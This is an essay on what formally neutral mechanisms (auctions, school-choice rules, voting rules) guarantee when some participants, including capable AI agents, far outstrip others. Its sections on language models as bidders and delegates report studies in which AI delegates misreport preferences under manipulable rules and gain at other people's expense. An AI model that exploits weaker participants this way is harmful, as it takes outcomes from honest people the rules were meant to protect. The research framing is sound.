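# Neutral mechanisms against superhuman optimizers: what fair rules guarantee when participants are unequal in capability

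## Mechanisms, neutral rules and unequal participants

In economics and game theory, a mechanism is a fixed procedure that turns participants' inputs into an outcome and shapes their incentives. In an auction, bids determine who gets the item and what they pay; in an election, votes determine who holds the seat. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with a more general definition, in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Many familiar mechanisms are formally neutral, meaning that they treat participants alike and name no person or favoured outcome. A bid of 100 counts the same whoever makes it. Software already bids and trades alongside people, and as it becomes more capable than they are, it matters what equal rules still guarantee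 to everyone else.

### Incentive compatibility and equilibrium

A designer usually wants the outcome to depend on participants' true preferences, much of which they keep private. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting honestly. A majority vote between two options has this property, since a voter who prefers A can never help A by voting for B. A vote among three candidates can lack it, because someone whose favourite is running a distant third may do better to vote for the more tolerable of the two leaders. A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid also lacks it. A bidder who offers the full amount the item is worth to them gains nothing by winning, so sensible bidders offer less.

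To predict behaviour when participants can gain by being dishonest, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of messages, one from each participant, in which no participant could do better by changing only their own message. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. For example, if everyone in a large election votes for a candidate they all dislike, that is an equilibrium, because no single voter can change the result by switching. Predicting an equilibrium also requires the strong assumption that every participant finds their best reply to the others.

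The Nobel Prize explainer illustrates this with the sale of a piano. The piano is worth x to Erika, who owns it, and y to Peter, and each knows only their own value. They name prices at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, he buys at the midpoint. If both were honest, the piano would change hands whenever Peter valued it more. But by asking a little more than x, Erika loses only the sales on which she would have gained almost nothing, and she gets a better price on all the others. Peter has the same reason to bid low. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium Erika asks 2x/3 + 1/4 and Peter offers 2y/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if y exceeds x by at least 1/4. They miss many worthwhile sales, but most of those would have produced small gains, so they still collect about 84% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite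 proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can do better on average in this setting.

Now suppose that only Erika is strategic. Peter bids exactly what the piano is worth to him, and Erika knows he does. Her best price becomes 2x/3 + 1/3. Averaged over all the possible values, she gains 0.111 and he gains 0.037, compared with 0.083 each if both were honest and 0.070 each if both were strategic. The rule splits the difference between the two prices in all three cases, but when only Erika is strategic, she gains three times as much as Peter.

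Careful design can undo some of this. The revelation principle implies that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, a designer can build another mechanism that has the same outcomes and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. In effect, the new mechanism shades each trader's bid for them by the amount a strategic trader would have chosen. Under such a rule, the honest Peter would again expect 0.070. But the designer must know how the values are distributed, and honesty is Erika's best reply only because Peter is honest too. A strategy-proof mechanism meets a stricter standard, under which honest reporting is a best choice for each participant whatever the others do.

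### Credible neutrality

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a mechanism as "an algorithm plus incentives" in a 2020 essay for the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto. He argued that credible neutrality is what makes a large and mutually suspicious public accept a mechanism. A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against specific people.

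His standard example is the rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH". Miners are computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions, or block, to a blockchain, and ETH is Ethereum's currency. (Ethereum has since given up mining, but Bitcoin still uses it.) The contrasting rule gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of good code. Outsiders can check who mined a block far more easily than whether Bob earned his coins, so they will suspect favouritism even if he deserves them.

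Buterin gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

- Write no specific people or outcomes into it.
- Make the code public, and let anyone verify that it runs as written.
- Keep it simple.
- Do not change it too often.

The reasoning behind the last two is less obvious. A designer who can adjust fifty interacting parameters can probably produce whatever result they want, which is mostly impossible with only one or two. Each change to the rules also gives the designer a new chance to help friends and hurt enemies, knowing where both currently stand. Buterin also asks for something close to what game theorists call common knowledge. Participants must see that the mechanism is fair and that the others see it too, or they will worry that the others are about to leave.

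All four rules protect participants from whoever writes or runs the mechanism, but do much less to protect them from each other. A public, simple and rarely changing rule is also easy to study for weaknesses, and Buterin says that keeping rules open while making them resistant to attack will be a particular challenge.

He also concedes that neutrality is never total. Block rewards favour people whose connections give them access to hardware and cheap electricity. The 2 ETH rule fixes what a block earns but not how many blocks each miner can afford to produce, so how far rewards concentrate depends on costs. Neutral rules therefore don't guarantee equal results. One test of neutrality is whether swapping two participants' inputs also swaps their outcomes. The block reward passes this test, and would still pass if one miner collected nearly all the rewards.

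### Repeat players in even-handed courts

The same problem arose in law long before blockchains. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter asked who would do well in courts that apply general rules without regard to who the parties are. He divided litigants into one-shotters, such as a person hurt in a car accident, and repeat players, such as the insurance company on the other side. His typical repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to plan for the long run.

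Galanter lists nine advantages that repeat players have. They draft the form contract before any dispute begins, have specialists at hand, and get to know the court's staff. An insurer with thousands of claims can risk losing some to do better overall, while a claimant with one big claim has to worry about losing everything. The most interesting advantage is that a repeat player can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one, which Galanter calls playing for rules. He quotes Stewart Macaulay's study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future, while the dealer just wanted the money. This led to a run of precedents that favoured the manufacturers, even without biased judges.

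The courts' restraint widens the gap. The judge acts as an umpire and leaves the parties to gather evidence and argue, as if they had equal money, skill and means of investigation. Galanter argues that the more the court leaves to the parties, the more it helps the richer and more experienced side. A legal system that is formally neutral between haves and have-nots "may perpetuate and augment the advantages of the former".

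Galanter called his essay speculative, but most of the evidence supports it. He cites a sample of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities, in which businesses and government bodies won more and lost less than individuals did as plaintiffs. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) reports that, in studies of American trial courts, governments do better than businesses and businesses do better than individuals. Win rates are an awkward measure, however, because repeat players choose which cases to fight. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, add that it can be hard to say who won, since a party may win in court but get nothing it could not have had without suing. They also point out that Galanter's argument is about a party's position, though it is commonly misread as a claim that the rich always win. A one-shotter can gain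 much of the repeat player's position through, say, a tenants' union or a specialist lawyer who takes a share of the winnings.

Some of the nine advantages do not carry over to an auction or a block reward. For example, participants cannot befriend a clerk when code applies the rules. Preparation, volume and the freedom to choose when to play do carry over, and software can have a great deal of each.

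### Four kinds of advantage

Capability asymmetry is a large gap between participants in planning, search, speed, number of copies or productive resources. Under neutral rules, it can benefit the more capable participants in four ways.

One is better strategy, which was Erika's only advantage. How much it helps depends on the game. Slonim and Leider (2006), in *Does experience always pay?*, start from two earlier experiments in which experienced players earned significantly more than novices. Those were constant-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses. In four games where the total was not fixed, Slonim and Leider found that experienced and inexperienced players earned about the same. They compared people with more and less practice, so their finding is better evidence about how the kind of game matters than about what a vastly stronger player could do.

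A capable participant can also look for exploits, moves that the rules allow but that defeat the rules' purpose. Galanter gives an example from consumer credit, where an old legal doctrine let someone who bought a debt in good faith collect it in full, whatever had gone wrong in the original sale. The doctrine was meant to help commercial paper circulate like money. Retailers used it to sell goods on credit and pass the debt to finance companies, so that a customer with a broken appliance still had to pay.

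A participant can also exploit a neutral rule by posing as several people. One of Buterin's examples of a credibly neutral rule hides any post that five people flag as bad, so anyone who controls five accounts can hide whatever they like. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, or more plainly a false-name attack.

The last advantage is cheaper or more productive resources, like the miner's electricity. Because it involves no cunning, it is the hardest advantage to object to or design away. A strategy-proof auction makes clever bidding useless to someone acting alone under one name, but a bidder with ten times the money can still bid honestly and outbid everyone every time.

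### AI agents as players

The capability gap can be partly measured. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation organization METR, measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. The update adds tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could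 be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. That weakness offers limited reassurance about neutral mechanisms, because it is very easy to check whether a bid won, a trade made money or a block earned its reward.

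Buterin has been optimistic about such players. In January 2024 he sorted the uses of AI in cryptocurrency into four groups: AI as a participant in a mechanism, as a user's interface to it, as the rules themselves, and as the goal of the whole system. In the first group, designers keep the mechanism roughly as it was and AIs become the players. He considered this group "the most immediately promising and the easiest to get right", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024). Part of the attraction is that software can bid or vote on questions too small to be worth a person's time. He gave his sharpest warning about assumptions that might fail when discussing the last group, in which developers try to build a single decentralized AI for other applications to trust.

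This comparative claim is plausible. If the rules already cope with strangers who want to cheat, a new kind of stranger should not matter much. The opposing worry is that keeping a mechanism roughly as it was also keeps its assumptions about who will use it. Its designers may have assumed that participants are about equally good at finding their best move, that each appears only once, and that none has time to search every rule for gaps. A superhuman optimizer, a participant that pursues its goal under the rules better than any human can, may fit none of these assumptions. Any guarantee that depended on them would then fail, even if nobody changed or broke the rules. The usual inspection would not catch this, because people check credible neutrality by reading the design, and the design of the five-flag rule is the same whether the flags come from five neighbours or from one program with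 five accounts.

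## Guarantees that hold whatever the other participants do

Any promise that honest participants will do well depends on some assumption about everyone else. Economists distinguish three such promises.

- A dominant-strategy guarantee, which is what makes a mechanism strategy-proof, assumes nothing about how the others behave. It covers every combination of reports they could send, whether foolish, malicious or brilliant.
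- A Nash guarantee holds only if the others play their parts in an equilibrium.
- A Bayesian guarantee suits participants who do not know each other's preferences. It holds on average, if the others play their equilibrium parts and everyone shares the same correct beliefs about which preferences are likely. The piano sale in which Erika and Peter both shaded their prices had an equilibrium of this sort.

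Let u(m, r) be what a participant gains by sending message m when the others send reports r. Under a dominant-strategy guarantee, u(honest, r) ≥ u(m, r) for every m and r. Under a Nash guarantee, the recommended message has to be best only against the r that the others send in equilibrium, and under a Bayesian guarantee, only on average, given the shared beliefs about r.

However well a rival plans, it can only send a message, and the dominant-strategy inequality holds for every message it could send. The weaker equilibrium guarantees give some protection against a clever opponent, because nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium alone. They fail when the person plays slightly wrong, which a better player can exploit, or when the rival knows more than the shared beliefs account for.

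### One item, two auctions

Suppose an item is worth 60 to you and 50 to a rival. In a second-price auction, each of you submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. You bid 60, your rival bids 50, and you win and gain 10. The economist William Vickrey, who analysed this auction in 1961, saw that your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay. Bidding above 60 changes the result only when the rival's bid lies between 60 and yours, and then you pay more than the item is worth to you. Bidding below 60 changes the result only when the rival's bid lies between yours and 60, and then you miss a purchase worth making. A rival who knows you will bid 60 cannot profit from this, since winning would mean paying 60 for something worth 50 to them.

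In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a person who values the item at 60 has to bid below 60 to gain anything. They bid 45 and hope to gain 15. A rival who values the item at 50 and predicts this bids 46, wins, and gains 4, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

In a first-price auction, following the equilibrium does not protect a person from a rival who can foresee their bid. When n bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere from zero up to some maximum, the standard equilibrium is to bid (n − 1)/n of one's value. With two bidders and values between 0 and 100, a person whose value is 60 therefore bids 30. If the rival also bids half of its value, the person wins 60% of the time and expects to gain 18, the same as in a second-price auction. But a rival who foresees the bid will outbid the person whenever it values the item at more than 30. The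 person then wins only 30% of the time and expects to gain 9. Knowing about the rival's foresight doesn't help, because no other bid brings the person more than 9. In the second-price auction, the person still expects to gain 18 against a rival with the same foresight, as long as the rival cares only about its own profit.

People are also much worse at first-price bidding. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, reconstructed human bids from the summary statistics of published experiments and found an average error of 24.8% of the typical equilibrium bid in first-price auctions, compared with 5.6% in second-price ones. A first-price auction therefore leads people to make larger mistakes and lets a better player profit from them. The second-price guarantee has limits, however, because false-name bidding can undermine similar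 auctions that sell several items at once.

### Honest lists under the Boston mechanism

School choice raises the same problem without money. Until 2005, Boston assigned pupils by a rule that economists now call the Boston mechanism. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes it in detail. Families ranked up to five schools. Each school had a priority order, which could favour pupils who had a sibling there or lived within walking distance, with a lottery to break ties. In the first round, each school considered only the pupils who had ranked it first, and made final admissions in order of priority until it ran out of seats or applicants. In the second round, schools with seats left considered the second choices of pupils still unplaced, and so on down the lists.

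Suppose that schools A, B and C have one seat each, and that students U, S and T all prefer A, then B, then C. U has the highest priority at A, and S has the highest priority at B. If all three are honest, U gets A in the first round, S gets B in the second, and T is left with C. But if T sees that A is out of reach and ranks B first, T gets B in the first round, because nobody else ranked it first. B then has no seat left when it considers second choices, so S ends up at C despite having priority over T at B, because S honestly ranked B second.

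Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, gives S the seat back. Students again apply to schools in the order of their lists, but each school holds its applicants provisionally and compares them with anyone who applies later. T applies to B first, and B holds T. A turns S away, and S applies to B. B then keeps S and rejects T, who ends up at C, so the trick gains T nothing. More generally, a rejected student competes for their next choice on the same terms as if they had ranked it first. Honest ranking is therefore a dominant strategy for students, provided they can list as many schools as they like.

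Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, proved that the example is typical of the Boston mechanism when some students are sincere and others are sophisticated. Sincere students report their true preferences, and sophisticated students make a best reply to everyone else. A matching is stable if no student would rather attend a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. They showed that the equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable matchings of a modified economy in which sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones. In the example, the effect is the same as if the district had moved T ahead of S at school B. Pathak and Sönmez also proved that, in the equilibrium that is best for the sophisticated students, each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance, which gives them good reason to defend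 the Boston mechanism even though it treats every submitted list alike.

### The Boston records

Boston's school officials wanted evidence that families did this, so they gave the economists their records. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues concentrated on the 2001–02 school year, when 151 families ranked the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, first and only 45 ranked it second. That makes sense if families knew that first choices would fill the school. When the economists asked whether every nearby family ranked the Lyndon first, officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority. A parents' group in the west of the city advised members either to put a less popular school first or to choose a safe second choice. The district's guide also suggested considering "less popular schools" as a first choice.

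Other families apparently did not know how to rank schools strategically. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats, and 618 families ranked it first. Another 536 ranked it second, which gave them no chance of a seat there. In the entering elementary grade, 202 pupils got none of the schools on their lists. The economists could test alternative lists for 159 of them, and found that 64% would have got a school they had listed if they had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top. Most needed to remove only their first choice.

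This test changes one family's list at a time, so it does not show that all of them could have gained together, and the economists could not observe anyone's true preferences. Still, it is strong evidence that families lost places through bad strategy. The district's usual measure of success, the share of pupils given their first choice, would not have shown the problem, because many families had already stopped asking for the school they wanted. On the lists as submitted, the Boston mechanism gave 77.9% of these pupils their first choice, and deferred acceptance would have given 73.7%.

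In July 2005 the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategize or who strategize badly.

### Can sincere students gain from the old rule?

The theorem of Pathak and Sönmez requires every school to rank all students strictly, but real priorities are coarser, with large groups of tied students separated by lottery. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that this difference matters a great deal. If others know that a sincere student will always rank a popular school first, sophisticated students have a reason to rank another school first, and the sincere student faces less competition. In large random markets where all students tie, neither the share of students who would strictly prefer to be sincere nor the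 share who would prefer to be sophisticated shrinks towards zero. Likewise, many sincere students prefer the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance, and many prefer the reverse.

*Welfare of Naive and Sophisticated Players in School Choice* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2011) gives a model in which the effect is easy to calculate. In one example, 100 students all rank three schools in the same order, and the schools have 30, 40 and 30 seats from best to worst. The best school is worth 1 to everyone and the worst 0. The middle school is worth 0.8 to half the students and 0.1 to the other half. Half of each group are sophisticated, and the rest rank the schools sincerely. Under deferred acceptance, everyone has a 30% chance of the best school and a 40% chance of the middle one. Under the Boston mechanism, the 25 sophisticated students who like the middle school rank it first and all get in. That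 leaves 75 students competing for the best school, so a sincere student's chance of it rises to 40%, while their chance of the middle school falls to 20%.

Under the Boston mechanism, the expected utility of sincere students rises from 0.34 to 0.42 if they care little for the middle school and falls from 0.62 to 0.56 if they like it. Sincere students who don't yet know which group they belong to would slightly prefer the Boston mechanism, by 0.49 to 0.48. Sophisticated students who like the middle school do best, going from 0.62 to 0.80.

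Field studies are as mixed as the theory. Babaioff and colleagues cite research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona in which both sincere and sophisticated families gained from the Boston mechanism, and sophisticated families gained more. They know of one study, from Beijing, in which sincere students gained relative to sophisticated ones. In Amsterdam, students did better under deferred acceptance. So the reply is right that sincere students do not always lose. But a sincere student cannot guarantee a gain, because it comes from how other people respond to sincere students. Babaioff and colleagues say that the advantage depends on the market and on how widely people know who is sincere.

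A more practical objection to strategy-proofness is that it limits what a designer can achieve. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, point out that it imposes a condition at every possible combination of strategies, while a Bayesian guarantee imposes conditions at only one. In the first of their two laboratory tests of the Boston mechanism, the equilibrium required high-priority students to misreport their preferences strategically. They had to rank the best school first and the third best second, because low-priority students would already have taken the second best. Subjects failed to find this equilibrium even with repetition and feedback, and were generally far from a best reply.

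In the second test, honesty was the Bayesian equilibrium. Subjects were about as honest as under deferred acceptance, and they got better schools. Featherstone and Niederle do not recommend the Boston mechanism for most cities, but they suggest that designers could tune a rule to local preferences and get some of the same benefit. This seems reasonable when participants know equally little about each other. It would be riskier with a participant who could forecast the actual lists, because that participant would know which schools were about to have spare seats, and honesty would no longer be its best reply.

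### Why people misreport anyway

Strategy-proofness makes honesty a best choice, but it doesn't ensure that people are honest. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied the Israeli system that has matched graduate students with psychology programmes since 2014, using a version of deferred acceptance. Applicants rank funded and unfunded places in the same programme separately. Funding brings prestige and has no conditions, so it is hard to see why anyone would prefer an unfunded place. Yet of the 704 lists where this mistake was detectable, 137 (19.5%) ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one, even though the organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was safe. Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make the mistake, which reduces the harm, but some applicants lost funding they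 would otherwise have received.

Hassidim and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which about 30% of subjects misreported under deferred acceptance, and a survey of American medical students in which 17% said the list they submitted was not their true order. A participant that never makes such mistakes therefore keeps some advantage even under a strategy-proof rule. But people lose only through their own errors, which is much better than also losing to a rival's skill.

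The economist Shengwu Li responded in 2017 with a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. At any point where a participant might first depart from the recommended strategy, the worst that can happen if they follow it must be at least as good as the best that can happen if they depart. The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at 60 might lose with a bid of 60 and gain nothing, or might win with a bid of 55 at a price of zero and gain 60. To see that 60 is the better bid, they have to compare the two bids separately for each possible bid by the rival.

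An ascending clock auction has the same outcome and passes the test. The price rises steadily, and each bidder decides whether to stay in or drop out. For a bidder who values the item at 60, dropping out at 40 earns nothing, and staying in until 60 earns nothing at worst, so the bidder doesn't need to reason about the rival. In the human results that Shah and colleagues reconstructed, the average error was 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock when bidders could not see others leave, and 3.5% when they could.

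No version of deferred acceptance is obviously strategy-proof for arbitrary school priorities, so this remedy isn't available in most cities. A better explanation may help a little. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* reports a laboratory experiment in which many participants learned to calculate the algorithm's results but still did not understand that honesty was safe. A "menu" description worked significantly better. It explains that the other participants' reports determine which options are open to you, and that you then get the one you ranked highest. The average effect on behaviour was still small.

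### Language models as bidders and delegates

Earlier language models made these mistakes too. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. Four older models bid too low on average, by between $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The most common plan was to bid just under one's value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction but pointless in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about equally often under both rules. An ascending clock reduced Gemma's average shortfall to $0.30. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would bid, which a bidder in a strategy-proof auction doesn't need to do, raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

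The problem has nearly disappeared in more capable models. In the same auctions, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the honest bid by an average of three cents. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rule as a menu, a style of explanation that helps people, and described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid perfectly under the usual wording, now missed the honest bid by an average of $8.70. It often derived the correct equilibrium for a first-price auction, though it was not bidding in one. The new wording did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

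*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as delegates for people seeking jobs or school places. Five agents ranked five openings, and every agent knew everyone's true preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. Under deferred acceptance, the agents were honest about 95% of the time in the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with people, compared with about 55% for people. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents frequently misreported their preferences. The misreporting agents often got a better match than they would have if everyone had been honest, at others' expense.

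The agents were not reliably rational either. Under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule that in effect lets students swap their priorities, Gemini's rate of honest reporting was mostly only between 70% and 90%. But the contrast between deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism matters more for anyone facing such agents. Capable delegates tend to be honest or manipulate depending on which benefits them. A city using the Boston mechanism could once rely on many parents strategizing badly or not at all, but cheap AI delegates would remove that protection. Some other manipulable rules rely on beneficial lies being hard to compute, which is also weaker protection against software.

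AI could help people as an adviser instead of replacing them. Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*, registered a trial with 200 planned participants, half of them with access to a chatbot that explains the rules but may not recommend a choice. Some participants face ordinary deferred acceptance, and others face a reversed version in which the best choice is to submit one's true ranking upside down. The reversed version is a good test of whether participants understand the rules, because people who are honest out of habit will get it wrong.

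### The guaranteed floor

A participant who makes no mistakes may still get very little. Their guaranteed floor is the payoff they can secure by their own choices, however the others act. In a second-price auction, a bidder who bids their true value never loses money, but their floor is zero because someone else may bid more. Strategy-proofness means only that no other bid would have done better against the bids the others made.

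A rival that wants to do harm can still do so. In the auction with values of 60 and 50, a rival who is certain that the person will bid 60 can bid 59, which cuts the person's gain from 10 to 1. The rival earns nothing by this, and if it misjudges and bids 61, it pays 60 for an item worth 50. But it might still want to drain a competitor's budget before the next auction. Bidding 60 is still the person's best reply to a bid of 59, but if the rival always bids just below what it expects the person to bid, the person would be better off with a reputation for bidding 51. A dominant strategy is best against every fixed set of reports, but this does not cover a rival that predicts people's reports and adjusts its own to them.

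Under deferred acceptance, what a student is guaranteed depends on priorities. If a school has ten seats, a student among the top ten in its priority order cannot lose a place there to anyone, so an honest list secures that school or one the student likes better. Student S has this protection at school B. Under the Boston mechanism, S could also have secured B, but only by ranking it first and giving up any chance of A. A student without priority anywhere may have no protection under either rule. Featherstone and Niederle's first test had five students and four seats, and two students had low priority at every school. Under deferred acceptance, one of those two got the worst school and the other got nothing, and neither could have improved their chances with a different list.

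A mechanism can also guarantee a good minimum outcome without being strategy-proof. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose a piece. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser wants only chocolate. A cutter who knows this can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, and the cutter gets almost three quarters of the cake. The cutter benefits from knowing the chooser's tastes, but the chooser still gets more than half of what they wanted, and no cutter, however clever, could have left them with less than half.

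## Guarantees that depend on limited computing power

A strategy-proof rule protects honest participants from an opponent of any strength, but no acceptable rule is strategy-proof for elections with more than two candidates. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. Their theorem covers any rule that uses voters' rankings to pick one winner without chance. If voters may hold any ranking, at least three candidates can win, and no single voter always gets their way, then for at least one set of preferences, some voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

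In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) name the two best-known ways around the theorem, allowing payments and restricting the preferences people can have. A second-price auction uses payments, and deferred acceptance assumes that pupils care only about their own school. A committee choosing a chair usually can't use payments or assume that its members' preferences are restricted.

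Suppose nine people elect a chair by instant runoff. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and those ballots pass to the next name on them. The true preferences are:

- Four voters prefer C, then B, then A.
- Three voters prefer A, then B, then C.
- Two voters prefer B, then C, then A.

If all nine voters are honest, B drops out first, both of B's ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 6 to 3. Suppose instead that one of A's three supporters ranks B first. C then has four first choices, B has three and A has two, so A drops out. A's remaining ballots pass to B, who beats C by 5 to 4. The voter who lied prefers B to C, and so got a better result by lying.

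B would also have beaten either rival in a two-way vote, so the lie arguably gave the committee a better chair. But to find the lie, the voter had to know or guess the other eight ballots and work out who would drop out first.

### Making lies hard to find

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if profitable lies exist but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. They constructed a rule for which finding one is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other search problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that finding a profitable lie is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which becomes instant runoff when there is one seat.

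The difficulty appears only when there are many candidates. A voter has six possible rankings to try with three candidates and about 2.4 quintillion with twenty. Friedgut and colleagues point out that a single voter's problem cannot be computationally hard when the number of candidates is fixed, because the voter can try every ballot. Computational difficulty therefore does not protect the committee above.

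*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) justifies the approach by arguing that when programs vote, the would-be manipulators are software agents with "neither human intuition nor the computational ability to solve NP-hard problems". This was a fair description of software at the time. Perhaps no machine will ever be able to solve NP-hard problems efficiently in every case, but a manipulator only needs to solve the election it is in.

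### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so a rule can be NP-hard to manipulate even if most real elections are easy to manipulate. The single transferable vote seems to be an example. It is one of the very few rules that are NP-hard for a lone manipulator, but *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites experiments from 2010 in which Toby Walsh found the rule easy to manipulate.

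Friedgut and colleagues asked how often a random lie would benefit a voter. They considered three candidates, assumed that every ranking was equally likely, and replaced one random voter's ballot with a random one. Let ε be roughly the share of elections whose results would have to change to turn the rule into one of the theorem's exceptions, a dictatorship or a choice between two candidates. They proved that the chance of a profitable lie, added up over all voters, is at least a constant times ε⁶. For a fixed ε, at least one of the n voters therefore has a chance of success that shrinks no faster than 1/n.

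Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended this to four or more candidates, for rules that treat the candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz removed that condition in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011). This was useful because when two voters disagree about two candidates, any rule that does not use chance has to favour one of the candidates or one of the voters.

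In these larger elections, a voter lies at random by shuffling four neighbouring names on a ballot. The chance that this works falls only polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, so a program that can test many ballots can realistically search for a successful lie. But the chance that Mossel and Rácz prove is tiny. For n voters and k candidates it is at least ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸k¹⁶⁷), a bound that is below one in 10²⁰⁰ for ten voters and four candidates. They did not try to find the best possible bound. Their theorem rules out a voting rule that makes manipulable elections exponentially rare when all rankings are equally likely, but it is very little help in estimating a real committee's risk. Walsh's experiments are better evidence on that.

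In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured how much ability a manipulator needs. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and some polling information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, but not the other ballots.

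The networks easily learned to manipulate the Borda count, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them. They had little success manipulating instant runoff, even though an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot could gain a lot by doing so. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, which always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head if there is one. Either rule would have elected B in the example above without anyone lying.

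The result for instant runoff looks reassuring if all voters are about as able as the small networks. If one voter is much closer to the ideal manipulator, it can profit from lies that the others cannot find. Some of the gap comes from information about how others vote. Even a highly skilled voter cannot see secret ballots, but one that forecasts them well can close part of the gap.

A computational barrier therefore stops only the weaker participants. It is worst for honest voters when just one participant can cross it. A barrier that nobody could cross would be as good as strategy-proofness, and if everybody could cross it, voters could at least respond to each other's manipulation. Friedgut and colleagues mention that perhaps only a few voters could manipulate efficiently, which they see as a reason not to give up on computational barriers. They had in mind voters whose preferences happen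 to put them in the right position. If the few are instead the most capable participants, it is worrying that only they can manipulate.

### Feasible truthfulness

Computing limits also affect mechanisms that would otherwise be strategy-proof, because the organiser may be unable to calculate the right outcome. Suppose a market is renting out two stalls. Ann would pay 10 for both and has no use for one alone. Ben would pay 8 for the left stall, and Cara would pay 7 for the right. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to such cases, makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. It picks the allocation with the highest total value and charges each bidder the value that the others lose because that bidder takes part. Ben and Cara win, for a total of 15. Without Ben, Ann would win both stalls, worth 10 to her. With him, the other bidders get only Cara's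 7, so he pays the difference of 3. By the same reasoning, Cara pays 2.

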